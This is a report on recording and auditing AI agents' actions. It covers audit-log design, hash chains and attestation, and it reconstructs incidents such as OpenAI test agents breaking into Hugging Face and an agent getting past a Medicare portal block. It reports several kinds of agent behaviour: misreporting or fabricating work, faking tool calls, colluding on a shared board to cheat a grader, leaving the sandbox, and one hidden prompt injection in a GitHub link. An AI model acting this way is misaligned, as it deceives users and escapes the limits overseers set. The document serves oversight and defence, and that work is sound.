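Asking another language model to judge success from the conversation helped little. Even with the full task specification, none of the five models Advani tried as judges scored above 0.65, where guessing would score 0.5. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. Querying the payment service to check whether a refund went through avoids this problem.

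Coding agents make similar claims. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it reached the agent. By that lenient measure, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 percent of those incomplete runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5 percent it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the faults planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4 percent.

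These rates come from five demanding scenarios. The researchers made the file sets large and complicated partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so rates in ordinary work may be much lower. But training has not removed the problem. OpenAI had earlier rewarded models for admitting failure on impossible tasks, and the later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews.

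Results from real work are less extreme, but agents' reports are still often unreliable. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 agents' reports to developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37 percent). Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to an agent's conduct. The agent had reported its own work inaccurately in 22.58 percent of these episodes, and that share grew over time even as the total number of episodes fell. The count excludes false claims that no developer noticed.

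In some cases, agents fabricate what they report. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark that puts agents under pressure, describes a Gmail task in which Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of permitted queries, deleted nothing and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. In a task about returning an Amazon purchase, GLM 5.3 FlashX invented tool results and return numbers after its requests failed. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 679 cases in which agents misrepresented their actions to users, including one in which an agent left one of 15 files unchanged but reported that it had changed it.

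A list of tool calls exposes fabricated actions, but it would miss most of the errors that Yang and colleagues found when they classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. Only 13 misstated which actions the agent had taken or what an action had changed, while 235 overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". Every action in its trace was real, but it had pushed to a different branch from the one the developer needed. The record therefore also has to show the state that the actions produced.

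A reviewer can automatically check an agent's reports against a trace of its actions. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the preceding records. It caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught 60 percent when given the same records and only a simple request to find unfaithful claims. Better records would help too. The researchers could not classify 56 of the 395 withdrawn claims they started with, because the records did not show the state of the work at the time.

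### The contents of one entry

An audit log is a record of actions and authorization decisions that an organization keeps so that others can check it later. For the broken lamp, the entry for the refund could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 88,214; requested October 6, 2026, 14:02:11 UTC, answered 14:02:12 |
| Run | Trace 7c1e, step 4 |
| Agent | Complaints agent, copy 3, with its own credential |
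| User | The customer who logged in to account 20915 |
| Delegation | The complaints service allowed one refund on order 4417, up to 40 dollars, for complaint 5530 |
| Model | The provider's name and dated version; the retailer's instructions, version 12 |
| Policy | Version 31 |
| Inputs consumed | The complaint, customer history and order record, each with a hash of its exact text |
| Tool call | Issue refund; order 4417; 40 dollars; request key 5530-1 |
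| Authorization decision | Allowed under the rule for order 4417; no human approval required |
| Result | The payment service accepted the request under reference R-90817 |
| Resulting state | 40 dollars refunded on order 4417, as read from the payment service at 14:02:15 |

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text, and it changes if anyone alters the text.

Real records often lack the identity fields, even though they seem obvious. The agent's name was missing from 9,114 (44 percent) of the 20,574 sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. The larger of their two collections, with 14,789 sessions, did not record which model was used, so the researchers could not compare models. A retailer with such a log could not tell whether a run of bad refunds began with a new model. Without the policy version, it also could not tell whether the rule was bad or the gate had misapplied it.

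The record must keep inputs in the form the agent received them. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that worked on GitHub issues. They hid instructions for it inside a link with no visible text. A person viewing the page saw only blank space, but the assistant read the raw text, including the instructions. A log of screenshots would have shown an issue that looked harmless.

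The result and the resulting state need separate fields because a service can accept a refund and fail to pay it later. If the bank rejects the payment on Thursday, the retailer should add a new entry and leave the old one unchanged. A request can also time out, leaving the agent with no answer, and the correct entry is then "unknown" until someone has read the state back. A second attempt might pay the customer 80 dollars, but the request key lets the payment service recognize the repeat. It also lets an investigator see that two attempts produced one refund.

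The log should also include the calls that the gate refused. If an agent tries to refund eleven orders and the gate refuses every call, the payment service will have no record of the attempt, but the attempt is an important sign that someone has injected an instruction.

Neray wanted visibility to cover why something happened as well as what happened. The model's written reasoning is worth keeping, but it is another account by the same model, and Smyth and colleagues cite studies in which such explanations left out what had determined the answer. A better test is to use the exact inputs to rerun the step many times, with and without a suspicious sentence, and compare how often the model asks for the refund. This works only while the provider still offers that version of the model.

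### Where to capture the record

No single component can fill in every field.

| Capture point | Records well | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime | Model inputs and outputs, tool calls and their order | What a command does after it starts, and the final state of outside systems |
| Tool gateway | The tool, its arguments and the authorization decision | Calls that go around the gateway, and the material that led to a call |
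| Operating system | Programs, files and network connections | The purpose of an encrypted request, and work on other companies' machines |
| Receiving service | The change it made and when | Calls that never reached it, the reason for a call, and which agent acted if several share an account |

The runtime's record is the most detailed, but it may be split across separate logs. Many coding agents hand parts of a job to helper agents, and the products that Smyth and colleagues tested stored the helpers' activity in different ways. The researchers had to gather and combine these logs before they could tell which files the agents had read. The main agent's log alone would cover the helpers' work only through what they reported back, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on such reports without checking them.

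An agent may also be able to falsify a record it can access. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. The process that writes the log should therefore run outside the agent's sandbox, use a credential the agent cannot use, and take each tool call from the gateway instead of from the agent's text.

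The retailer then needs a way to match the records. If the refund request carries the key 5530-1 and the payment service stores it, a short program can compare the agent's log with the payment records every night. A log entry with no matching payment points to a failed refund or a false entry. A payment with no matching log entry means that the log is incomplete or that someone else used the agent's credential.

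Shared accounts make this comparison unreliable. Suppose the agent issues refunds through the account of an employee, Maria, who also issues refunds by hand. The payment service attributes all of them to Maria. The retailer can match some refunds to the agent by time and amount, but if two 40-dollar refunds on similar orders go out in the same minute and one was fraudulent, the payment record can't show whether Maria or the agent issued it. The same problem arises if three agents share one account. This is another reason to give each agent its own credential and record the person it acts for in a separate field.

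Shared or trusted identities also weaken monitoring. Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research tested two commercial agent products in 2025 and ran commands on the machines behind both. Existing monitoring did not flag the malicious activity because it came from trusted internal services instead of outside addresses. The researchers also found that the agents' internal activity (their reasoning, chosen actions and the results they read) was "not always logged". Ordinary system logs still recorded what the agents did to the machines, so an investigator could have found a harmful command without finding the message that caused it.

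They attribute part of the gap to scale. A coding assistant on one computer can easily write a local log, while a large commercial agent may spread one task across several machines and services. They give no rate for the missing records, and two products are too few to show how common the gap is.

There is also no good count of how many organizations keep records like the refund entry above. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argue that companies lack the monitoring systems that regulators assume they have, but theirs is an opinion article that cites no survey of deployers. Vendors' descriptions of what their products can record do not show how many customers turn recording on, or whether the records are complete. Oso, for example, advertised "full trails of every action, tool call, command, and LLM response" without publishing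 any test of completeness.

### Traces, spans and a common format

Software engineers already use traces to follow one request through several services. A trace is divided into spans, each of which records one operation's start, end and details. Each span also records the identifier of the span that started it, so the spans form a tree. In the lamp example, the top span covers the whole complaint. Below it are spans for each model call, for reading the customer's history, for the refund and for the email. Under the refund span are two more, for the gate's check and the request to the payment service.

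The tree links each refund to its complaint, even when the agent handles forty complaints at once and their events are mixed in the log. The times show that the gate took a few milliseconds and the payment service a second. If the retailer sends the trace identifier with each request, its own services can attach their spans to the same tree. An outside payment company usually will not send its spans back, so the retailer has to store the payment reference instead.

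OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines a widely used format for traces and conventions for naming their contents. By late 2025, its conventions for generative AI covered model calls, agent runs and tool calls, with standard names for details such as the model, the tool and the number of tokens. The project still marked these conventions as under development, so the names could change. Recording prompts, tool arguments and results was optional because they may contain sensitive data. The conventions had no standard names for several fields in the refund entry, including the delegation, the policy version and the authorization decision. A company could add these fields under its own names, but other companies' tools would not recognize them.

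OpenTelemetry, LlamaIndex, Langfuse and other groups were working on the wider problem when Eykholt and colleagues ran their tests. In July 2026, Srikumar and Nguyen were still calling for a shared format for recording the model, tools and data an agent had used. Chu's survey of attacks on agents includes a proposed structure for action logs. Until one format is widely accepted, a company that uses agents from three vendors will probably have to translate between three sets of records.

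Even in a common format, traces can be too incomplete to serve as an audit log. Engineers use them mainly to find slow or failing services, so they often keep only a sample, and the software that sends spans may discard some when it is overloaded. These gaps are harmless when measuring average speed, but a missing span could be the record of a disputed refund. The retailer can use the same identifiers in the traces and the audit log, but should make the gate write the audit entry before it lets a refund proceed, which means refunds have to wait if the log is unavailable.

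### Exposing later changes

Someone who misused the agent may also want to change the log. A hash chain makes this easier to detect. Let *e*ᵢ be the *i*th entry and *H* a hash function. Starting from a fixed value *h*₀, the software calculates

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

and stores the result with each entry. Every hash thus depends on all the entries before it. If someone changes a refund in entry 1,000 from 400 dollars to 40, the hash for that entry no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it.

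An intruder who can rewrite the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every later hash, which takes a computer very little time. Detecting this requires a copy of a hash kept outside the retailer's systems. The retailer could send its latest hash to its accountants every hour. If anyone later changes an entry made before a hash was sent, the recalculated hash will not match the accountants' copy.

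Removing the newest entries is harder to detect, because the shorter chain that remains has no errors. Only a hash held elsewhere can show that the log was once longer. With 10,000 complaints a month and four tool calls for each, the retailer adds about 55 entries an hour, so copying the hash hourly leaves roughly that many exposed at any time. Copying it after every refund would add little overhead and remove most of that exposure.

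The hash chain doesn't reveal events that nobody logged. If the agent issued a refund through a connection the gateway doesn't cover, every hash will still match. The hashes will also match if an entry was false from the start, because the chain can prove only that the entry has not changed. The nightly comparison with the payment service catches both problems.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a research system for running agents in the cloud. Omega logs when each agent starts and stops, its tasks, its requests to models, tools and other agents, and each policy decision. The agents cannot write to the log directly. Omega encrypts each stored entry and gives it a number from a protected counter that can only increase. If an attacker replaces the log with an older copy, the copy's number is too low. Omega also returns the relevant part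 of the log with each result, so the user can check it immediately.

### Proving which software wrote the log

All this assumes the logging software is the version the retailer chose. A company that rents computers has to trust the cloud operator for this, unless it uses hardware attestation. The processor then signs a statement containing hashes of the software it started, and the customer compares them with the expected values. Omega extends the statement to cover the graphics processor, the model, the agent's code, the policy, the input and the output. A successful check shows that a particular result came from those components, even if the cloud operator is hostile.

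| Part that Omega measures | Time |
|---|---|
| Platform | 8.3 seconds |
| Model | 15.6 seconds |
| Agent | 1.6 seconds |
| Input and output of one request | About 0.2 seconds |

Together these come to almost 26 seconds for a first request. Omega can store and reuse most of the measurements, so a later request to the same agent needs little more than the last 0.2 seconds. Excluding measurement time, each turn of the agent's work took an average of 7 percent longer than on ordinary virtual machines and 36 percent longer than in containers, which are lighter and less isolated.

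The prototype lacked one of the planned layers of isolation, and the tests ran without the software check at start-up. Bodea and colleagues estimate that the missing layer would add at most 0.03 percent overhead. They don't report the overhead of logging separately. They assume that the hardware works correctly and exclude physical attacks.

Attestation establishes which agent ran, but that agent can still follow an injected instruction or falsely tell a customer it made a refund. Attestation also doesn't cover what happens inside the payment company's systems. For a retailer that refunds lamps, separate credentials and an outside copy of the hash are a better first step. Attestation is more useful to a bank that must convince an auditor that neither its own staff nor its cloud provider changed the software.

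### Records that others can use

A company's own log does not help a payment service that wants to know whether a request came from an agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and co-authors, considers this wider problem. It defines visibility as information about who uses agents, where, how and for what purpose, and assesses three ways to provide it.

Agent identifiers show that an interaction is the work of an agent and may also show which one. The payment company could use an identifier to apply a lower refund limit or to find the retailer when something goes wrong. Real-time monitoring checks for problems while the agent works and can lead to an intervention. Activity logs record inputs, outputs and actions for later study. More detail makes each of these measures more informative and more intrusive.

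Chan and co-authors also consider who would keep the information. A company that hosts an agent can record most of its activity. Someone who runs an openly available model on a private computer may keep no log, so any record would have to come from the services the agent contacts or from the computing provider. If a few large companies collected most of these records, they would gain considerable power over users and competitors. The paper describes these options but does not test how well the measures work, so it supports the case for identifiers without showing how many harmful actions they would help trace.

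The EU's AI Act will require that high-risk AI systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organizations that use the systems must keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

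The retailer's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk under the Act, but a bank's agent that assesses borrowers would. The Act sets detailed minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems. For other high-risk systems, including the bank's agent, it describes what the logs must make possible. An auditor who reads those requirements narrowly could accept a log that omits the delegation or the resulting state.

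### Privacy, secrets and storage

A log of the agent's actions protects customers, but it also stores their data in another place. A complaint about a lamp may mention an illness or a divorce, and the customer's history shows where she lives and what she buys. Tool results can contain passwords or access keys. Anyone who breaks into a complete log gets all of this, and employees with access to it can read far more than the agent's permissions ever allowed.

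A hash chain makes the conflict worse, because deleting a customer's message from an entry breaks the chain. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data deleted. The retailer can satisfy both demands by keeping the messages in a separate encrypted store and putting only their hashes in the chain, which then still verifies after a message is deleted. A plain hash of an email address offers weak protection, since anyone can hash a list of likely addresses and look for a match. The software should add a random value to each text before hashing it, and delete that value along with the text.

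An entry should name the credential the agent used but never include the credential itself. A filter can remove anything that looks like a key before the software writes the entry. Such filters miss keys in unusual formats, so access to the message store should require a stated reason and be logged too.

Srikumar and Nguyen consider cost another obstacle. In their example, a bank records every model call, reasoning step and tool call of the agents that register new clients, and storing and processing the result becomes impractical. They give no figures, and much depends on how the software stores the text. An agent's model usually receives the whole earlier run again at each step. If every step adds *c* kilobytes, saving each model input in full over *n* steps takes

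*c* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

kilobytes, while saving each new piece once takes only *c* × *n*. For a coding agent that takes 300 steps and adds 4 kilobytes at each, that is about 181 megabytes compared with 1.2. For the retailer, a five-step complaint takes 60 kilobytes even by the wasteful method, or 600 megabytes for 10,000 complaints a month. Storage on that scale is cheap.

Analysing the records costs more than storing them, and the data may be split among several companies that do not share it. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend recording more for risky agents and less for harmless ones, citing network security, where companies may log one packet in a thousand. Sampling can answer questions about averages, such as how often the agent reads a customer's history before issuing a refund, but it is unlikely to help in a dispute over one payment, because a one-in-a-thousand sample will almost certainly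 not include that payment.

The retailer can keep an entry for every refund, email and refused call, since these are few and someone may ask about any of them. It can delete the full text of ordinary complaints after a few months and keep the text longer where a customer has disputed the outcome. It should not delete text too soon, because text planted in an agent's memory may not take effect for weeks, and by then the original message may be the only evidence of where it came from.

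## Reconstructing incidents from the records

Two incidents in 2026 show how much investigators can learn from an agent's records. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. In June, another OpenAI agent had got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had records of its agents' actions in both cases, but took eight days to notice the first intrusion and at least six weeks to notice the second.

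### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they all installed software from one shared internal service. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they turned this service into a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

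Many of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | After an alert, OpenAI's responders find agents using the shared service as a message board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
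| July 5 | After the service fails, responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it. OpenAI takes it offline and rebuilds it. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service and start a new message board. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems, until Hugging Face cuts off their access. |
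| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible. |
| July 19 | An alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems leads it to stop the test. |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face. |

### What each company could see

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the records of its own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the safety filters of commercial AI providers could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so Hugging Face analysed the logs on its own machines with GLM 5.2, an openly available model. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

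The resulting timeline showed how far the intruder had got, including its ability to change private source code, but did not show who had sent the agents. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had described the attacker as an autonomous AI agent and gone to law enforcement.

OpenAI had the missing evidence in its transcripts, which recorded the agents' actions and reasoning. But it had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding work rather than research tests. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

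The link emerged from a different investigation. After the alert on July 19, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account with another company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Hugging Face had found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's internal service in its own investigation.

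When OpenAI later collected transcripts for METR, its search terms included Hugging Face's web address. If the transcripts were already searchable on July 17, the same search could have identified the agents three days earlier.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI also missed several warning signs before the attack and failed to act on them. More logging would not have corrected the judgement of the leaders responsible for incident response. Responders had read the right records and correctly identified the message board on June 27, two weeks before the attack, but OpenAI says the significance of the agents' communication was not apparent to those leaders at the time.

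### How the investigators read the records

Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16. They worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much to read in the time they had, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents classify the material and select excerpts for people to check. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 worth of computing credit, which OpenAI provided free.

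To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that agents in their collection had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, but that the collection contained only a little over 90 percent of it because many transcripts had gaps. The retailer's nightly comparison of its log with the payment records works the same way.

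The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The investigators had to estimate those times, and checked their method against the exact times of 20 tool calls that OpenAI retrieved for them. A time stamp on every action would have made these estimates unnecessary.

The analysis agents were unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They produced well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting what mattered most. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described an attempt to insert malicious code into a private Hugging Face project without making clear that the attempt was deceptive.

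GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and METR cannot rule out that it deliberately misled the investigators, though they noticed no case of this. Repeating part of the analysis with another developer's model would have been a useful check.

### Evidence about motive

The first explanation for the attack was that the agents wanted the answers to their test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for the answers, and OpenAI's technical report also describes an attempt to steal solutions. But METR found that within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. They wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the grader worked.

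The investigators used analysis agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysis agents labeled 97 of them as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of earlier attempts. The labels gave the grader as the main motive for about 60 percent of the agents and solutions or records for about 30 percent. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives were often hard to separate.

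An agent's written reasoning may not reveal why it acted, but here the messages agree with it. In the day and a half before the attack, most activity on the board concerned ways to fool the grader. The evidence is therefore strong that the agents wanted to cheat, but weaker that they cared more about the grader than the answers. Hugging Face could not have determined which they cared about more from its own logs, because an agent looking for either would have downloaded much the same files.

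The transcripts also bear on DeBardeleben's claim that the agent never departed from its objective. The instructions limited each agent to one specified weakness in one program, and agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. At least one refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A monitor that compared the agents' actions with their full instructions could have found a conflict.

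### What remained uncertain

At least 96 of the transcripts contain faked tool calls. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning about tampering concerned the automated grader, not people. The investigators could not rule out more skilful faking, which would be harder to detect. Agents could also have altered the message board, because OpenAI copied it on July 20, after they had gained administrator control of the system that stored it. METR considers it unlikely that agents changed the messages in any important way.

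The investigators don't know why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 UTC on July 12. They suspect that an outside process ended the runs but haven't identified it. They also don't know whether the agents' methods of cheating would have worked.

OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13. The questions did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations, which could take weeks or months, to cover such root causes. OpenAI did examine the training and found that agents' attempts to probe systems outside their task had become more common during one training run, but METR did not check this finding.

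The investigation was also less independent than an official inquiry would be. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account. METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting decisions.

### The Medicare portal

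On June 18, an OpenAI agent was researching Australian government spending on medicines when a Medicare statistics portal blocked its access to some information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent got around the block and opened public and non-public files. OpenAI said the files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

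OpenAI found the intrusion in August during a review of past agent activity, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. The records must therefore have already existed, but nobody had recognized what they showed. OpenAI had started the review partly because of the Hugging Face attack in July, and might not have looked without it.

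OpenAI informed Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, on September 10. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI wrote to a general public inbox. Services Australia told the national cyber security centre five days later, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on September 23. Business Today's *OpenAI AI agent bypassed restrictions on Australian government health website* says that OpenAI first verified what the agent had accessed. That may explain part of the delay, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning before it finished checking.

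It is less clear what the government recorded. Officials are examining why their systems did not flag the intrusion. The portal may not have logged the agent's requests, or it may have logged them without anyone noticing.

| Record | Missing | Unread or misjudged | Not shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, Hugging Face case | Parts of many transcripts | Yes, until July 20 | No significant delay after OpenAI made the link |
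| Hugging Face's | The identity of the agents' operator | No | Hugging Face disclosed the attack after three days |
| OpenAI's, Medicare case | Unknown | Yes, until August | Yes, until September 10 |
| The Australian government's | Unknown | Unknown | Not applicable |

### METR's collection of incidents

Two cases are too few to show how often agents hide what they have done. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, and two from AI companies that contributed them anonymously. The catalogue scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop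 the agent. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, ranks the cases within each level.

Of the 44 cases, 25 involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs. METR infers that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases if someone had applied it, but OpenAI had transcripts that no one read.

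The absence of erased evidence is partly a result of how METR found the cases. An incident can enter the collection only if someone discovers it, and an agent that erases the evidence makes discovery less likely. Let *q* be the share of all incidents in which an agent erases the evidence, *d*₁ the chance of discovering such an incident, and *d*₀ the chance of discovering any other. The share with erased evidence among the discovered incidents is then

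*qd*₁ / (*qd*₁ + (1 − *q*)*d*₀).

Agents could be erasing evidence fairly often even if none of 44 discovered incidents involves erased evidence, because people may be much less likely to discover such incidents. Suppose, hypothetically, that agents erase the evidence in 10 percent of incidents, and that people discover 1 percent of those and 50 percent of the rest. Only about 0.2 percent of discovered incidents would then involve erased evidence, and a collection of 44 would have about a 91 percent chance of containing none.

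The collection has other limits too. METR found more than 100 successful attempts to cheat in its own tests and included only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its models, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more detail. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents. The collection is good evidence that agents deceive their users, but it doesn't show how often they do so or whether they ever succeed in hiding it.

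### Four delays

The time between an agent's action and a warning to the people it affects has four parts. Someone or something must record the action, notice that it was wrong, attribute it to a particular agent and operator, and tell those affected. In the Medicare case, the whole process took 84 days.

| Delay | Hugging Face case | Medicare case | Does better logging shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
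| Recording | Apparently short for most actions | Unknown; OpenAI had usable records by August | Yes |
| Noticing | About 2 days for Hugging Face, 8 for OpenAI | 44 to 74 days for OpenAI | Only if someone or something checks the logs |
| Attributing | 7 days after Hugging Face cut off access; 1 day after OpenAI's alert | Apparently none, since OpenAI was reviewing its own agents | Yes, if both sides record details that match |
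| Telling those affected | Same day | 10 to 40 days | Slightly |

The ranges for Medicare reflect the lack of an exact date in August for OpenAI's discovery.

Better logging would have helped most with attribution. Hugging Face could not identify the agents by name because the agents were using other people's credentials, which a rule requiring every agent to identify itself would not have prevented. The same credentials, server names and storage accounts appeared in both companies' records, which connected them. An operator that logs which outside services its agents contact and which credentials they use can search for such matches as soon as another organization reports an attack.

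In both cases, OpenAI's longest delay was in noticing the incident, and logs shorten that delay only if a person or a monitor examines them. Infosecurity Magazine praises AISI for containing its own agents within an hour, but that hour is counted from the alert, which came days after the activity started. OpenAI says the monitor it now runs on its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The company made this claim in hindsight and gave no false-alarm rate.

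An alert helps only if it leads to a decision. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This rule might have stopped the test on June 27, when the alert was real and staff let the test continue.

Notifying the people affected by an incident depends mostly on human decisions. Complete logs would have let OpenAI verify sooner what its agent had opened on the Medicare portal, but someone at OpenAI would still have had to find a better address for the notice than a public inbox. The retailer can decide in advance who will warn a customer if its agent sends her purchase history to a stranger. The deadline for that warning should run from the first credible evidence, not from the end of the investigation.

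## Combining the four parts

Each of the four parts can also use results from the others. An incident can become a simulated test, a test can lead to a new policy, and the records can show whether the policy worked. This makes the combination more useful than four separate tools, but it lets a mistake in one part spread to the others.

### The loop at the retailer

Suppose the retailer runs 500 simulated complaints before launch. The agent uses four tools and never needs to change a price, so the first policy allows only those four. In some runs it tries to refund several orders for one complaint, so the policy also limits each refund to the order in the task record.

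After launch, the policy gate enforces these limits and records every tool call. The first 30 days of records are the baseline, with refunds making up 5 percent of calls. In the third month, the refund share rises gradually and the CUSUM detector raises an alarm. Staff read the traces and find 40 complaints claiming that "your colleague already approved this". In each case, the agent issued the refund without reading the customer's history. The gate allowed these refunds because each one was within its limit.

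The staff anonymize several of these complaints and add them to the simulation. They also write reworded versions, and some in which a colleague really did approve the refund. The retailer then narrows the policy so that the gate allows a refund only after the agent has read the history. If the customer claims an earlier approval, the gate also requires that approval to be in the support queue.

The same traces show that customers with two broken items in one box often wait a day for the second refund, so the retailer widens the policy to allow both refunds when the order database lists a single parcel. A person has to approve this change, as with any widening. Both changes go through the simulation before the gate applies them.

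### Where the loop can go wrong

Tightening permissions changes the behaviour the baseline describes. Suppose the retailer replaces one broad history lookup with three narrow ones. For every 100 calls in the baseline (70 reads, 25 emails and 5 refunds), the agent now makes 240, of which 210 are reads. The population stability index between the old and new shares is about 0.19. That is higher than the 0.125 in the earlier example, where the share of refunds tripled, even though this change is harmless and that one could have meant many wrongful refunds. If the change sets off an alarm and the software responds by tightening permissions again, the agent may need still more calls and set off another alarm.

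The retailer can avoid this by setting a new baseline after a policy change, as it would after a change of model, and by blocking further automatic tightening until that baseline is ready. Counting refunds per complaint also helps, because the extra reads don't affect that number.

Repeated reviews make it more likely that the software will remove a permission the agent still needs. Suppose the agent needs to cancel a shipment about once every 90 days, at random, and each review removes any permission that went unused in the past 90 days. The permission to cancel has a 63 percent chance of surviving one review but only a 16 percent chance of surviving four in a row, unless someone restores it. Once the permission is gone, later logs cannot contain a successful cancellation, so the agent will appear never to have needed it.

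An incomplete log can cause errors in all the other parts. If some refunds go through a connection that the gate does not record, policy mining may remove the permission for them. The baseline will understate the number of refunds, and simulations built from past complaints will leave out those cases. Investigators will then have no record of what happened.

This also makes several checks less protective than they seem. Suppose three checks each miss 10 percent of bad runs. If their misses were independent, only 1 bad run in 1,000 would get past all three. But if 5 percent of bad runs never reach the log that all three use, at least 50 in 1,000 will get past them. The nightly comparison with the payment service is valuable because it uses a source outside the loop.

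Automatic revocation can cause damage by stopping work halfway. Suppose a product recall requires 300 refunds, and the sudden increase leads the software to revoke the agent's credential after 140. Some customers may have been refunded but not emailed, and the result of the last request may be unknown. If someone restarts the job from the beginning and the requests carry no keys to identify duplicates, up to 140 customers could receive a second refund. The software should normally let the agent finish the current complaint before stopping it, and keep a list of finished complaints. But it should stop the agent immediately if it starts sending purchase histories to strangers, because that harm is worse than a half-finished recall.

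### Turning evidence into a decision

The loop also needs a rule for when evidence should reduce an agent's authority. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, compares two kinds of rule. One adds up weighted risk signals and refuses an action if

Σ *w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ ≥ *τ*,

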